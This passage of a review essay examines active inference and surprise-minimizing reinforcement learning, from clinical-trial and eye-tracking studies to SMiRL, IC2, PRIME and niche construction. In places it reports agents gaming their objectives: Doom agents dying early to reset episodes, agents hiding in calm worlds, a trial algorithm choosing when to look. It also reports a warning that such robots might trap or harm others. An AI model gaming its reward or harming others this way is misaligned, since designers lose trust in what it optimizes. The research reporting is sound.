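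The same researchers simulated a clinical trial of a treatment that turns out to be harmful. Participants arrive in groups of eight. For each group, the algorithm decides whether to treat a third, a half or two thirds of them, and when to check who is still alive. Over 16 groups, maximizing information gain led to later checks than choosing at random, because a person who is alive at a late check was also alive at every earlier time. The estimates of survival improved only marginally.

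The researchers then added a preference for observing survival rather than death, which raised a problem much like the dark room. Everyone is alive at enrollment, so an algorithm that prefers to observe survival should check immediately, before anyone can die. They avoided this by making the preference grow with the time since enrollment. The algorithm checked later as a result, and once it inferred that the treatment might be harmful, it gradually assigned more people to the placebo.

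That is a desirable result, but it depended on the designers noticing the loophole. A preference for *seeing* people survive is different from a preference that they survive, and an algorithm can satisfy the first by choosing when to look. The example also shows that preferences can protect participants, since an algorithm that maximized information alone could give people a harmful treatment as long as the results were informative.

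### What simulations by proponents can test

Researchers who develop active inference ran most of these simulations and chose the tasks, the preferences and the rival agents. Still, if they remove one term and leave the rest of the agent unchanged, the difference in behavior is good evidence of what the term does in that agent. Nuijten and colleagues have published their code, so others can check it, and Friston and colleagues say they will release theirs. Failures that researchers report in their own agents, such as the wrong rule at trial six, are particularly informative because the researchers had no incentive to produce them.

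Such simulations are weaker evidence that active inference is better than the alternatives. A rival agent can lose because of its planning method rather than its objective, as the utility agent did in the maze. The simulated worlds also fit the agents' models unusually well. The mouse knows everything about its maze except where the cheese is, the true rule is one of the 81 candidates, and the clinical trial data come from the same model that the algorithm uses to analyze them. These tests therefore exclude the failures that Rainforth and colleagues warn about, which occur when no setting of the model matches reality.

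A simulation also cannot establish that people or animals minimize expected free energy. *Decision, Inference, and Information* calls this a modeling postulate, comparable to the assumption that agents maximize expected utility. A simulation works out the consequences of the postulate, but testing whether the postulate describes real agents requires observing them. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) adds that active inference is better understood as a flexible set of axioms for building models than as a single model of a process. A good fit to human behavior therefore supports the researcher's particular model. It supports the wider theory only to the extent that rival theories would have had trouble producing a model that fits as well.

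### Do people seek information this way?

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2018), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, cite evidence that people mix random exploration, in which they sometimes try an option other than the best one, with exploration directed at what they don't know. In their own simulations of directed exploration, an agent chooses between a safe small reward and a risky larger one whose odds it doesn't know. If the agent minimizes expected free energy, it favors the risky option at first because it can learn about the odds by trying it. An agent that explored at random would try the risky option regardless of how much it already knew about the odds. To support active inference, a study therefore has to show that people explore an option more when they are less certain about it.

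In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested this with the eye movements of 22 people. Each person saw a two-by-two grid of covered squares, and a square revealed its contents only while the person looked at it. They had to categorise the scene as "flee" (a bird next to a cat), "feed" (a bird next to a seed) or "wait" (a bird diagonally opposite a seed). A correct answer earned two points and a wrong one lost four. Each look deducted more than the last, starting at a quarter of a point.

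The researchers fitted two models to each person's eye movements, one with epistemic value and one without. They compared the models by log evidence, which measures how probable a model makes the data after allowing for its flexibility. The model with epistemic value had higher log evidence for every person, by a total of about 888 nats, or 40 per person on average. This is strong evidence that where people looked depended on what they could expect to learn.

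The model needed an addition, though, because many people followed a fixed pattern, such as scanning the squares in reading order or clockwise. Mirza and colleagues gave each person's model that person's favorite pattern as an extra option. People who relied less on these patterns categorized the scenes more accurately. With only four squares, a fixed pattern and an information-seeking one often produce the same sequence of looks, so the researchers suggest a larger grid might separate the two more clearly.

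The rival model also had a handicap similar to that of the utility agent in the maze. Both models looked only one move ahead. Without epistemic value, such a model can favor delaying a bad guess, but it doesn't favor informative squares over uninformative ones. Someone who planned the whole trial to earn points would have a reason to choose informative squares. If the three categories are equally likely, a blind guess loses two points on average. Looking at all four squares and then answering correctly loses only half a point, and answering correctly after two looks gains 1.25. The result is therefore strong evidence against a model in which people seek points by looking only one move ahead, but not against one in which they gather information to earn points later.

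*Action perception as hypothesis testing* reports that an information-seeking model reproduces key findings about where people look while they watch someone reach for a large or small object. The model directs each eye movement to the location that should best distinguish between competing explanations of what the hand is doing. Reproducing these findings makes the account more plausible, but a different model might reproduce them too, so comparing models on the same data would be a stronger test.

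In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to collect apples in an imaginary forest over 120 trials, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. One path always gave six apples. The other gave between zero and twelve, and tended to give many apples on some trials and few on others. On trials that allowed it, people could give a ranger one apple to find out which kind of trial it was, and they nearly always did. A model based on active inference fitted their choices better than two models based on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

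But paying the ranger was also the best way to get apples. Based on the payoffs in the paper, the risky path averaged 9.6 apples on generous trials and 2.4 on poor ones. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, the risky path averages six apples overall, the same as the safe path. Someone who asks the ranger can take the risky path on generous trials and the safe path on poor ones, which averages 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying. Even a person with no curiosity would therefore gain 0.8 apples per trial by asking. The comparison between models doesn't show whether people valued information for itself either, because the models differ in more than the information term. The recordings linked uncertainty to activity in frontal and central parts of the brain, among others, but people would need to track their uncertainty whether they valued information for itself or for the apples it brought.

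On poor trials in this experiment, people who had paid the ranger often took the risky path at first, although it gave 3.6 fewer apples on average. This suggests they gave up apples to learn about the path, but they didn't yet know the payoffs, and what they learned could earn them more later. They still took it occasionally towards the end, when they had much less to learn. The model doesn't capture these late choices, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may come from forgetting.

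When people didn't know which kind of trial it was, the two paths gave the same number of apples on average, but people could learn more by taking the risky one. An agent with even a slight preference for information should have favored it, at least early on. People chose the two paths about equally often. They may have placed no extra value on the information, or they may have valued it about as much as they disliked the risk.

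## Trained agents that hide, watch or intervene

The simulated mouse and the rule-finding agent started with models that researchers had written for them. Agents trained by reinforcement learning start with little or no knowledge and learn by trial and error. Researchers usually reward success at a task, but a few have rewarded low surprise instead, which tests the dark-room objection on agents whose behavior nobody scripted. Some of these agents hid, while others learned to play Tetris.

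### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave their agents no task. During each episode, such as one game, the agent keeps a running estimate p of which states are likely, based on the states it has visited so far. Its reward for a new state s is

reward = ln p(s)

which is surprise with the sign reversed. In Tetris, the estimate gives each square of the board its own probability of containing a block. If a square has been empty in nine of the ten frames so far, finding it empty again adds −0.11 to the reward, and finding a block there adds −2.30.

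An active inference agent usually has fixed preferences, but a SMiRL agent comes to expect whatever it has experienced, like the earlier creature that got used to the dark. It can therefore raise its reward by returning to familiar states or by changing which states are familiar. It can learn to do both because its inputs include its current estimate and the time elapsed.

The researchers used a small Tetris board, four squares by ten, with three-square pieces. New pieces keep creating new patterns unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimizing agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching the performance of an agent trained on a penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimizer learned to dodge fireballs.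 A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas novelty seekers jumped off both.

The agent can also start an episode with a history it never experienced. When the researchers began the Tetris history with a picture of a box or a checkerboard, the agent arranged its pieces to resemble the picture. This history works much like a prior preference, except that new experience gradually dilutes it.

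### Why calm worlds allow hiding

Berseth and colleagues call worlds like these unstable because they keep changing even if the agent does nothing in particular. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimizer, a novelty seeker and an agent acting at random. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from each of the other agents' entropies and added the two differences. A negative total indicates an unstable world.

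| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimizer minus random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In DefendTheLine, the enemies create so much variety that seeking novelty adds nothing, and an agent has to act skillfully to make its surroundings predictable. In Berzerk, random play is almost as predictable as the surprise minimizer's play, and the difference of 2.9 is smaller than the reported spread of 4.7. An agent in a world like Berzerk can keep its surprise low without learning anything useful, so hiding is a good strategy.

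The middle column of differences better indicates whether a game has entropy for a surprise minimizer to reduce than the total does. The surprise minimizer reduced entropy more in Gravitar than in Tetris, but Gravitar's total is still positive because the novelty seeker raised entropy by even more.

In unstable worlds, the end of the episode also acted as a dark room, which the researchers hadn't intended. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible because each new episode returned them to a similar starting state, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents tended to stack pieces in one tower and lose quickly, so the researchers reset the board after a loss but continued the episode. Friston's reply to the dark-room objection relies on surprise over the long run, but in these experiments the researchers had to prevent agents from ending episodes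 early.

The haunted house is a better example of an agent giving up short-term predictability. Enemies chase the agent through a building, and it can escape to a safe room on the far side. The doors change position in every episode, so looking for them is more surprising at first than staying put. The trained agent searched for the doors anyway, and its surprise was much lower once it reached the safe room. As in the earlier bet on A or B, the benefit of exploring outweighed the initial disadvantage.

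But the agent found this strategy only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. Without the bonus, it explored too little to reach the safe room. The humanoid on a treadmill likewise needed a novelty bonus to develop a better walk. An agent that only minimizes surprise can therefore miss a strategy that would reduce its surprise in the long run.

Later work added a reward for low surprise to the task reward. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) simulated a controller that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. With a weight of 0.12 on the surprise reward, the controller reached its best performance in roughly half the usual training time. With a weight of 0.25 or more, it did worse than with no surprise reward, and the researchers suggest it may have explored too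 little. The successful controller also pushed demand into tall peaks just outside the expensive hours. These peaks were cheap and predictable from day to day, but they would strain the grid if many buildings did the same.

### More surprise or less

If minimizing surprise works in unstable worlds and maximizing it works in calm ones, an agent could try to identify which kind it is in. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, began with two simple worlds, a maze and a field of randomly moving butterflies. An agent trained to minimize surprise stood still in the maze but caught butterflies, because each catch left one fewer moving object. An agent trained to maximize surprise found its way through the maze but avoided the butterflies.

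Their adaptive agent chooses one of these objectives at the start of each episode. It learns to favor the one that makes the entropy of its states differ most, in either direction, from that of a random agent. It chose to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in Tetris and in a large butterfly field. In a small field, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, it learned to avoid them. The rule measures the agent's influence over its surroundings, which isn't always useful. In the games Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the score produced about as much entropy as a random one, so neither objective was a good guide to playing well.

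Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, try to avoid the choice with a single reward, which they call PRIME. Its target is

expected information gain about how the world works − λ × expected noise in the next state

The information gain is the novelty term from expected free energy (G). The agent has no preferences, and the ambiguity term disappears because the agent sees the whole state. The researchers added the noise penalty themselves. The information term encourages the agent to explore while it has much to learn. Once it has learned how a region works, the penalty draws it towards less noisy parts of the world. PRIME estimates information gain mainly by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each situation.

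Each agent ran 15 times in small versions of the butterfly field and the maze. The maze figures are the best average success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| Surprise minimizer (SMiRL) | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
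| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

The surprise minimizer's failure in the maze is good evidence that hiding in calm worlds wasn't limited to the first experiments. The evidence for PRIME is mixed. It handled both worlds, but so did random network distillation, an older novelty bonus that rewards an agent for reaching states where a trained network can't yet predict the output of a fixed random one. PRIME also got worse in the maze after its early success, and by the end of training it reached the exit only 4% of the time. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected a decline, because an agent with nothing left to learn and no preference for the exit has no reason to go there. The information-seeking mouse in the T-shaped maze ignored the cheese for the same reason. Furutanpey and Dustdar recommend saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a task.

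The same problem has turned up in agents built on language models. Such agents often get a reward only at the end of a long task, so designers may add a reward at each step for correctly predicting the next observation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that when the training method scores each attempt relative to a group of others, this added reward makes training collapse at every model size, group size and fixed reward weight in the experiments. The only schedule that avoided collapse withdrew the added reward early, while it was still helping. The added reward was for accurate predictions rather than low expected free energy, so the result isn't evidence against the full formula. It does show that designers can accidentally create a dark room problem when they try to make an agent learn faster.

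### The two-room experiment

In most of the worlds so far, the agent could see everything, or nearly everything, that mattered. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) put an agent that sees only the squares around it in a world with an empty room and a busy room containing two moving particles. The agent can move to where it can't see the particles, or "tag" a nearby one to stop it permanently. It learns a model that tracks hidden states, so it can have beliefs about particles it can't currently see.

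The main comparison is between three objectives:

- Make observations familiar. This is SMiRL applied to what the agent sees.
- Gain information about the hidden state. This reward resembles epistemic value.
- Keep the believed state of the world the same over time. The agent averages all its beliefs during the episode and tries to keep the entropy of that average low.

An example with a single particle that jumps at random between four squares at every step shows why these lead to different behavior. An agent in the busy room can see all four squares, and one in the empty room can see none. Once the agent has settled into a routine, the values in nats are as follows.

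| Routine | Surprise of observations | Information gained per step | Entropy of the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide in the empty room | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Watch the particle | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Stop the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks only familiar observations can do equally well by hiding or by stopping the particle, but hiding doesn't require finding the particle first. An agent that seeks information should watch the particle, and has a reason not to stop it, because observing a stopped particle provides no new information.

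Only the third objective requires the agent to intervene. When the agent hides, each of its beliefs is spread over the four squares. When it watches, each belief is certain, but the beliefs keep changing, so their average is just as spread out. To concentrate the average on one square, the agent has to know where the particle is and keep it there.

The researchers tested two rewards based on the third objective. The simpler one, which they call niche creation, rewards the agent when its current belief is likely according to its average belief. Their main method, IC2, adds a bonus for uncertainty in the current belief, to encourage exploration:

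IC2 reward = −D[current belief ‖ average belief so far]

This bonus alone doesn't rule out hiding. If the agent hides and its belief stays evenly spread over the four squares, the current belief matches the average and the reward is zero, which is the highest possible value and the same as for stopping the particle. The trained agent stopped the particles anyway, perhaps because its model approximates beliefs with only five samples. Its beliefs about unseen particles would then tend to drift, which IC2 penalizes.

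Rhinehart and colleagues also tried two 3D worlds and a larger version of the two rooms with five particles. In one 3D world, a box bounces around a room, and the agent can freeze or trap it. In the other, a scenario from Doom, the agent stands in the middle of an arena and can turn and shoot at approaching monsters. They trained each agent three times and tested each trained version in 50 episodes.

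| Agent | Two rooms: particles stopped | Two rooms: particles in view | Larger rooms: particles stopped | Time box was captured | Monsters shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | 25% | 27% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 94% | 67% | 84% | 0 |
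| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Random actions | 61% | 28% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Comparison agent with privileged information | 98% | 91% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

The random agent is an important baseline because in a small space it often stops particles by tagging them accidentally. The SMiRL agent stopped far fewer, and the researchers observed that it often hid in the empty room. The information seeker had the particles in view about twice as often as the random agent but left them moving. Both results fit the four-square example.

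Niche creation did worse than the example suggests. Its objective favors stopping the particle, but the agent trained on it stopped fewer particles than the random agent in both versions of the two rooms. Adding either the information term or the uncertainty bonus helped a lot, which suggests that the agent needed an extra incentive to learn to find the particles.

The 3D worlds show what can go wrong when an agent values both information and control. The IC2 agent tended to freeze the bouncing box, while the agent that combined niche creation with information gain tended to trap it against a wall, where it kept bouncing back and forth. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the combined agent left the box moving because the movement still gave it information. In Doom, the pure information seeker turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the middle of the picture, because the monster's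 random movements kept providing information. The combined agent behaved similarly and shot no monsters. The information term had helped it in the two rooms but apparently outweighed the niche-creation term here, so the balance between them has to suit the world.

None of these agents minimized expected free energy (G). The information seeker comes closest, but it has no preferences. An agent that minimized G and preferred all observations equally would also watch the particle. In the four-square example, an agent minimizing G would do better to stop the particle only if its preference for seeing a stopped particle were more than four times its preference for seeing a moving one in any particular square. It would then intervene because of its preferences, which were also the reason for leaving the dark room earlier.

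The agents that used the learned model also depended on a separate exploring agent, which sought information about the model's parameters and collected data to train it. Their own rewards didn't encourage this kind of exploration. Without enough of it, the model might not include the particles, and an agent can't be uncertain about something missing from its model. An agent using that model could stay in the empty room with definite, unchanging beliefs.

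Rhinehart and colleagues chose these worlds because they contained moving objects that an agent could stop. Stopping them is harmless when they are colored dots, but the researchers warn that several robots with this kind of objective would probably learn to trap or disable one another. A robot near living things might trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more.

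### When imagined futures lose the obstacle

An agent that plans to gather information has to predict what it would observe. In a small maze, the designer can supply an accurate model, but an agent that learns from camera images relies on a model that may lose important details. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured this loss in a simulated car. They trained the model on 96,000 frames of expert driving. A planner then predicted 12 to 15 steps ahead and scored actions with terms adapted from expected free energy. It estimated epistemic value from the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next state.

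The car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 test drives when it had direct access to their coordinates. The researchers then tested it on one of the routes without the coordinates or the special steering rules that used them, and it avoided none of the nine obstacles.

To find out why, they trained a small detector to recognize obstacles from the model's internal state. They scored it by how often it ranked a random scene with an obstacle above a random clear one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.85 on states that included the latest camera image, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. The camera had captured the obstacle, but information about it gradually faded as the model imagined the future.

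The planner's information term did not reveal this. Used as an obstacle detector, the disagreement among the networks scored 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after fifteen. The five networks had learned to forget obstacles in the same way, so their predictions agreed. An agent that measures its ignorance by disagreement among its models will find nothing to learn where they share a mistake. This is similar to the problem with the earlier agent, which could only compare the wrong rules with each other.

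Low disagreement near an obstacle can be correct, since a good model could be sure that the obstacle is there. Here it was a problem because the networks agreed while the obstacle was fading from their forecasts. A related problem arose in Furutanpey and Dustdar's ensemble, where the networks became so similar that their disagreement fell to about one ten-millionth, so in effect only the counts rewarded exploration. But Rhinehart and colleagues' exploring agent also relied on disagreement, among seven models, and it collected good enough data for IC2 to work.

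The driving result comes from one trained model, three fixed routes and obstacles that didn't move. The detector had also learned only from states that included a camera image, so it may do worse on imagined states because they are unfamiliar. Kwon and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity alone would cause a single drop at the first imagined step, whereas the score kept falling. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because imagined states could become less familiar with every step. A detector trained on imagined states would be a better test, but the researchers didn't have the labels to train one.

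## Models of agents that change their environment

In the two-room experiment, the agents rewarded for keeping their picture of the world steady went out and stopped whatever was moving. Animals change their surroundings too, and biologists call this niche construction when it alters the conditions that the animals, their descendants or other species then face. Earthworms, for example, alter the structure and chemistry of the soil, so their offspring hatch into soil that differs from what the first worms found. *Multiple routes to adaptation*, a web page by advocates of niche construction theory, attributes the good match between worms and soil largely to these changes. On that account, the worms did not have to evolve the physiology typical of land animals.

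Biologists agree that animals change their environments, but disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, on a par with natural selection. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is, and also presents the case against. Natural selection systematically retains traits that help organisms reproduce, whereas an organism's effects on its surroundings can help or harm its reproduction. Critics therefore class those effects with tsunamis and volcanic eruptions, which change selection pressures without producing adaptation. Richard Dawkins accepts that a good dam can help a beaver's descendants and so preserve the genes behind dam building. But he regards most other effects of animals on their surroundings as by-products, too loosely tied to the animals' genes to count.

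Advocates reply that causation runs both ways, since organisms shape the environment that then selects among them. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, argue that two-way causation isn't enough to explain why organisms suit their environment, and that the explanation is that selection pushes them towards greater fitness. Haddad (2024), in *The Scope of Reciprocal Causation*, suggests that research programs should specify the timescale and level of detail of what they want to explain. Researchers could then take the soil as given when studying one worm's lifetime, but not when studying a thousand generations.

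### Learning the ground or changing it

Active inference researchers entered this debate with a simulation of "desire paths", the tracks people wear across a park by cutting the corner. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Jelle Bruineberg and his collaborators use free energy to measure how well an agent fits its surroundings. An agent can improve the fit by learning, or through actions that change its surroundings until they match what it expects.

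Suppose a patch of ground is open with probability p, and the agent expects it to be open with probability q. The agent's average surprise on stepping there is

average surprise = H(p) + D[p ‖ q]

where H(p) is the entropy of the ground's real behavior and D is the divergence of that behavior from the agent's expectation. If the agent expects open ground 90% of the time and finds it half the time, its average surprise is 1.204 nats. Learning can bring q down to 0.5, which removes the divergence but leaves 0.693 nats of entropy. If the agent instead keeps its expectation and wears the ground down until it is open 90% of the time, the average surprise falls to 0.325 nats.

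In a fixed world, the best an agent can do is match p. When the agent and the environment can both change, free energy is lowest at one or more combinations of the two. For example, the ground could be always open or always closed, with an agent that expects it to be that way. The researchers describe the outcome as a set of joint states that the system settles into. Which of these it reaches depends on how readily the agent and the environment each change.

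### Wearing a path across a grid

The simulated agent lives on an eight-by-eight grid of open and closed squares. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the top left one. At each move it can go up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It always knows its position, but it can tell whether a square is open or closed only by standing on it. Each trial lasts 16 moves, and the agent plans one move ahead.

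An agent that plans so little needs preferences that lead it to the goal step by step. The researchers based these on an imaginary walker that moves at random from the goal, mostly across squares the agent believes are open. The agent prefers squares where this walker is likely to be. It also incurs a penalty of 32 nats for squares that a similar walker from the starting corner would reach less than about 5% of the time. The agent recalculates these preferences after every move, as it learns about the grid. The researchers concede that the details are somewhat arbitrary.

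Each square has two sets of tallies, one for the agent and one for the ground. The agent adds one to "open" or "closed" in its own set according to what it sees. The ground's tallies set the real probability that the square will be open. Each visit adds one to the ground's "open" tally, whatever the agent sees, so the square becomes more likely to be open. The agent's model doesn't include this effect, because it treats the layout as fixed.

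The researchers varied the starting counts, which determine how much difference one more visit makes. If an agent starts with an eighth of a count for each outcome, a single "closed" observation raises its belief that the square is closed from 50% to 90%. If it starts with two counts for each, the same observation raises the belief only to 60%. Starting counts also determine how quickly the ground changes. For example, a closed square with no count for "open" changes quickly if it starts with one count for "closed" (yielding ground) and slowly if it starts with 16 (firm ground).

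| Visits | Yielding ground: chance of being open | Entropy | Firm ground: chance of being open | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 6% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.33 | 36% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.22 | 50% | 0.69 |

A new path makes the world less predictable before it makes it more so, and on firm ground the first 16 visits only make matters worse. (The paper is inconsistent about the values used. Its text gives the ground's starting tallies as 1/8 or 1,024, while its captions give 1 or 16.)

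On the first trial, a quick learner on ground that hardly changed headed straight for the goal, then explored nearby squares. On the second, it avoided the squares it had found closed. By the third it had found the shortest open route, and it kept to that route from the fourth trial on. The researchers then compared the free energy of quick and slow learners on both kinds of ground over 32 trials.

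| Agent | Ground | Behavior by the fourth trial | Free energy over 32 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | Firm | Follows the route that was already open | Lowest of the four |
| Quick learner | Yielding | Follows the same route, and doesn't use the squares it has opened | Rises sharply, then recovers |
| Slow learner | Firm | Has not learned an open route | Stays mildly raised |
| Slow learner | Yielding | Wears a direct path to the goal | Falls slowly but steadily |

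The slow learner made the clearest path because one or two bad experiences barely changed its expectations. It kept crossing closed squares on its way to the goal, and they had opened by the time it might have started avoiding them. The quick learner began to open a shortcut by stepping on closed squares, but it took another route after its first bad experience and didn't go back to find out whether they had changed. Over the longer series it did make a shortcut, but its model kept falling out of date.

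An agent that adapted to a nearly fixed world had the lowest free energy. Changing the world was therefore not an advantage in itself, since it helped the slow learner but made things harder for the quick one. This is consistent with the researchers' main point that the minimum need not occur when an agent adapts to a nearly fixed world.

The researchers also plotted how the agent's beliefs and the ground changed over time, using two dimensions that captured 98% of the variation. The agent and the ground necessarily end at the same point in these plots, because the researchers measured each one's distance from its own final state. The directions in which they moved are more informative. A quick learner and yielding ground moved in a common direction, but the slow learner and the ground did not, even though the slow learner made the best path. An agent can evidently build a useful niche without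 its beliefs closely matching the world.

### Treating the environment as a learner

Because the two sets of tallies follow similar rules, the researchers describe the ground as learning about the agent. Constant and colleagues turn this resemblance into a general theory. Their argument relies on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from everything else. In the earlier heater example, the sensor reading is a blanket between the heater and the agent's belief because, once we know the reading, also knowing the heater's state doesn't help us predict the belief.

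For a living thing, the blanket consists of sensory states and active states. The inside doesn't directly affect the sensory states, and the outside doesn't directly affect the active ones. Constant and colleagues point out that these conditions still hold if we swap "inside" with "outside" and "sensory" with "active". The agent's actions then count as the environment's sensations, and the environment's effects on the agent count as its actions. They argue that if we can describe the agent as inferring the state of its environment, we can equally describe the environment as inferring the state of the agent.

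They then argue that both reach their lowest free energy when the two synchronize, like pendulums hanging from the same beam. Their proof, which they call heuristic, covers the simplest case, where the inside and the outside mirror each other exactly. They extend it informally to cases where the two differ in structure, as an animal and a forest do.

Constant and colleagues simulate two songbirds with the same model of birdsong. Each sings for two seconds and then listens. Their songs drift apart when the birds can't hear each other and come to match when they can. In a second version, one bird holds firmer beliefs about how the song should go, and the other learns from it. Constant and colleagues propose that either bird can stand for the environment. An animal would then learn from ground that is hard to change, while ground that changes easily would take the learner's role as the animal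 reshapes it.

Constant and colleagues apply the idea to bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil, which crack palm nuts with stones. Young monkeys watch and imitate adults, but they also find hammer stones, bits of shell and oily residue where adults have worked. These traces last for years and draw the young back to practice. The researchers call such traces "salient", meaning that they offer a large expected information gain, and suggest that the traces save each generation some of the work of finding out what is worth learning.

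The theory also offers an answer to critics of niche construction. An animal's expectations guide the actions that change its environment, so the changes aren't random like those caused by an eruption. Because natural selection has retained the expectations that suit the animal's circumstances, the changes should, on average and over time, improve the fit between the animal and its environment. This argument is reasonable for nests and dams but weaker where an action suits an animal now and damages its food supply later. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has so far dealt only with positive feedback.

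### From cells to societies

*Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* (Ramstead, Constant and colleagues, 2019) extends the account to many scales. Each cell has a Markov blanket, the body made of those cells has its own, and so do groups and ecosystems. The units get larger and change more slowly at each step up. In an institution, for example, a receptionist would belong to the sensory states and someone who issues press releases would belong to the active states.

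The free energy of a group is the sum of its members' free energy, so the theory can be used to score the group as a whole. In one simulation from the paper, the researchers gave eight cells the same model of a target shape, including the chemical signals a cell should sense at each place in it. Each cell moves until the signals around it fit one of these places. Because the cells share the model, they can form the shape together, and their total free energy falls as they do.

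Societies are harder to model this way. Other researchers had objected that social groups may be too short-lived and loosely bounded to have Markov blankets, and Ramstead and colleagues concede that their earlier theory didn't explain how large groups form them. They now suggest that constructed niches help hold such groups together by making the right actions obvious. For example, a stranger can follow a trail across a park, and farmers can use an irrigation system to cope with a dry year. *Scale-free Niche Construction* extends the argument to robotics and AI, where agents can also use their surroundings as external memory. These are proposals about how to describe such systems, and they leave open whether the description predicts anything a simpler one wouldn't.

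### Three different claims

Writing on this subject often moves between three claims that need different support: that agents act to get the observations they prefer, that agents make the world easier to predict, and that the environment learns about agents.

Once a designer has specified an agent's preferences, minimizing expected free energy (G) leads the agent to seek the observations it prefers, although a large enough gain in information can outweigh those preferences. Minimizing G can also lead an agent to change its environment. Suppose an agent can either pave a patch of ground, which makes it always open, or leave it alone, in which case it is open at random half the time. If the agent's preferences assign open ground a probability of 0.9, paving has a G of 0.105 and leaving the patch alone has a G of 1.204, so the agent paves. Bruineberg and his collaborators compare such an agent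 to a "crooked scientist" who makes the expected results come true.

However, the agent has to know what paving does. The agent on the grid had no model of how walking affects the ground, so G did not include any benefit from making a path. The researchers say they could have given it this knowledge, and that it would then have planned a route and made it. They left the knowledge out because they wanted the path to emerge without a plan. It did, but only because their rule was that every visit opens the ground. If each visit had added to "closed" instead, as when feet churn a lawn into mud, the same agent would have ruined its own routes. Beyond these assumptions, the simulation showed that the path depends on how fast the agent learns relative to how fast the ground changes.

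Whether agents make the world easier to predict depends on whether the formula defines their preferences over observations or over states. Suppose the agent with the patch of ground likes seeing open and closed equally. Paving removes 0.693 nats of ambiguity but adds 0.693 nats of risk, because the agent will then see only one of the two. Both choices have a G of 0.693. If the designer instead specifies equal preferences over the two states of the patch, paved and unpaved, paving has a G of 0.693 and leaving the patch alone has a G of 1.386. Both choices carry the same risk in this version, so the agent prefers paving because it removes the ambiguity.

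Ramstead and colleagues say that organisms build unambiguous niches because ambiguity is part of expected free energy (G). That argument is incomplete when preferences are over observations, because risk can then rise by as much as ambiguity falls. The trail across the park is valuable to someone who wants to reach the other side, so its value comes from that preference.

The claim that the environment learns is the least literal of the three. In the grid world, the ground's tally is a memory in the sense that it records the agent's visits, but it can't record that the agent stayed away, and it makes no predictions. The researchers call the environment "merely reactive" and note that it doesn't form expectations or lure the agent into particular behavior. *Extended active inference*, which applies the same symmetry to human surroundings, puts "beliefs" in quotation marks when it attributes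 them to the environment.

*The Problem of Meaning* distinguishes "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. We can describe two coupled pendulums as inferring each other's states, but this mere active inference is only a description. Adaptive active inference requires a system that selects actions by their expected free energy and so can change its relation to its surroundings. The grid agent meets this requirement, but the ground does not. This also makes Constant and colleagues' songbirds a poor guide to the ground, since each bird's environment is another bird. A niche that consists largely of other animals may well contain things that literally learn.

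### Lifetimes and generations

Biologists distinguish two kinds of niche construction. Selective niche construction changes the selection pressures on a species, as when worms transform the soil over many generations. Developmental niche construction changes the conditions in which individuals grow up and learn, as when adult capuchins leave behind stones and shells. Fabry (2021), in *Limiting the explanatory scope of extended active inference*, adds a third process, organism-niche coordination, and argues that the three have different patterns of cause and effect. In her view, extended active inference can help explain organism-niche coordination but doesn't adequately capture either kind of niche construction.

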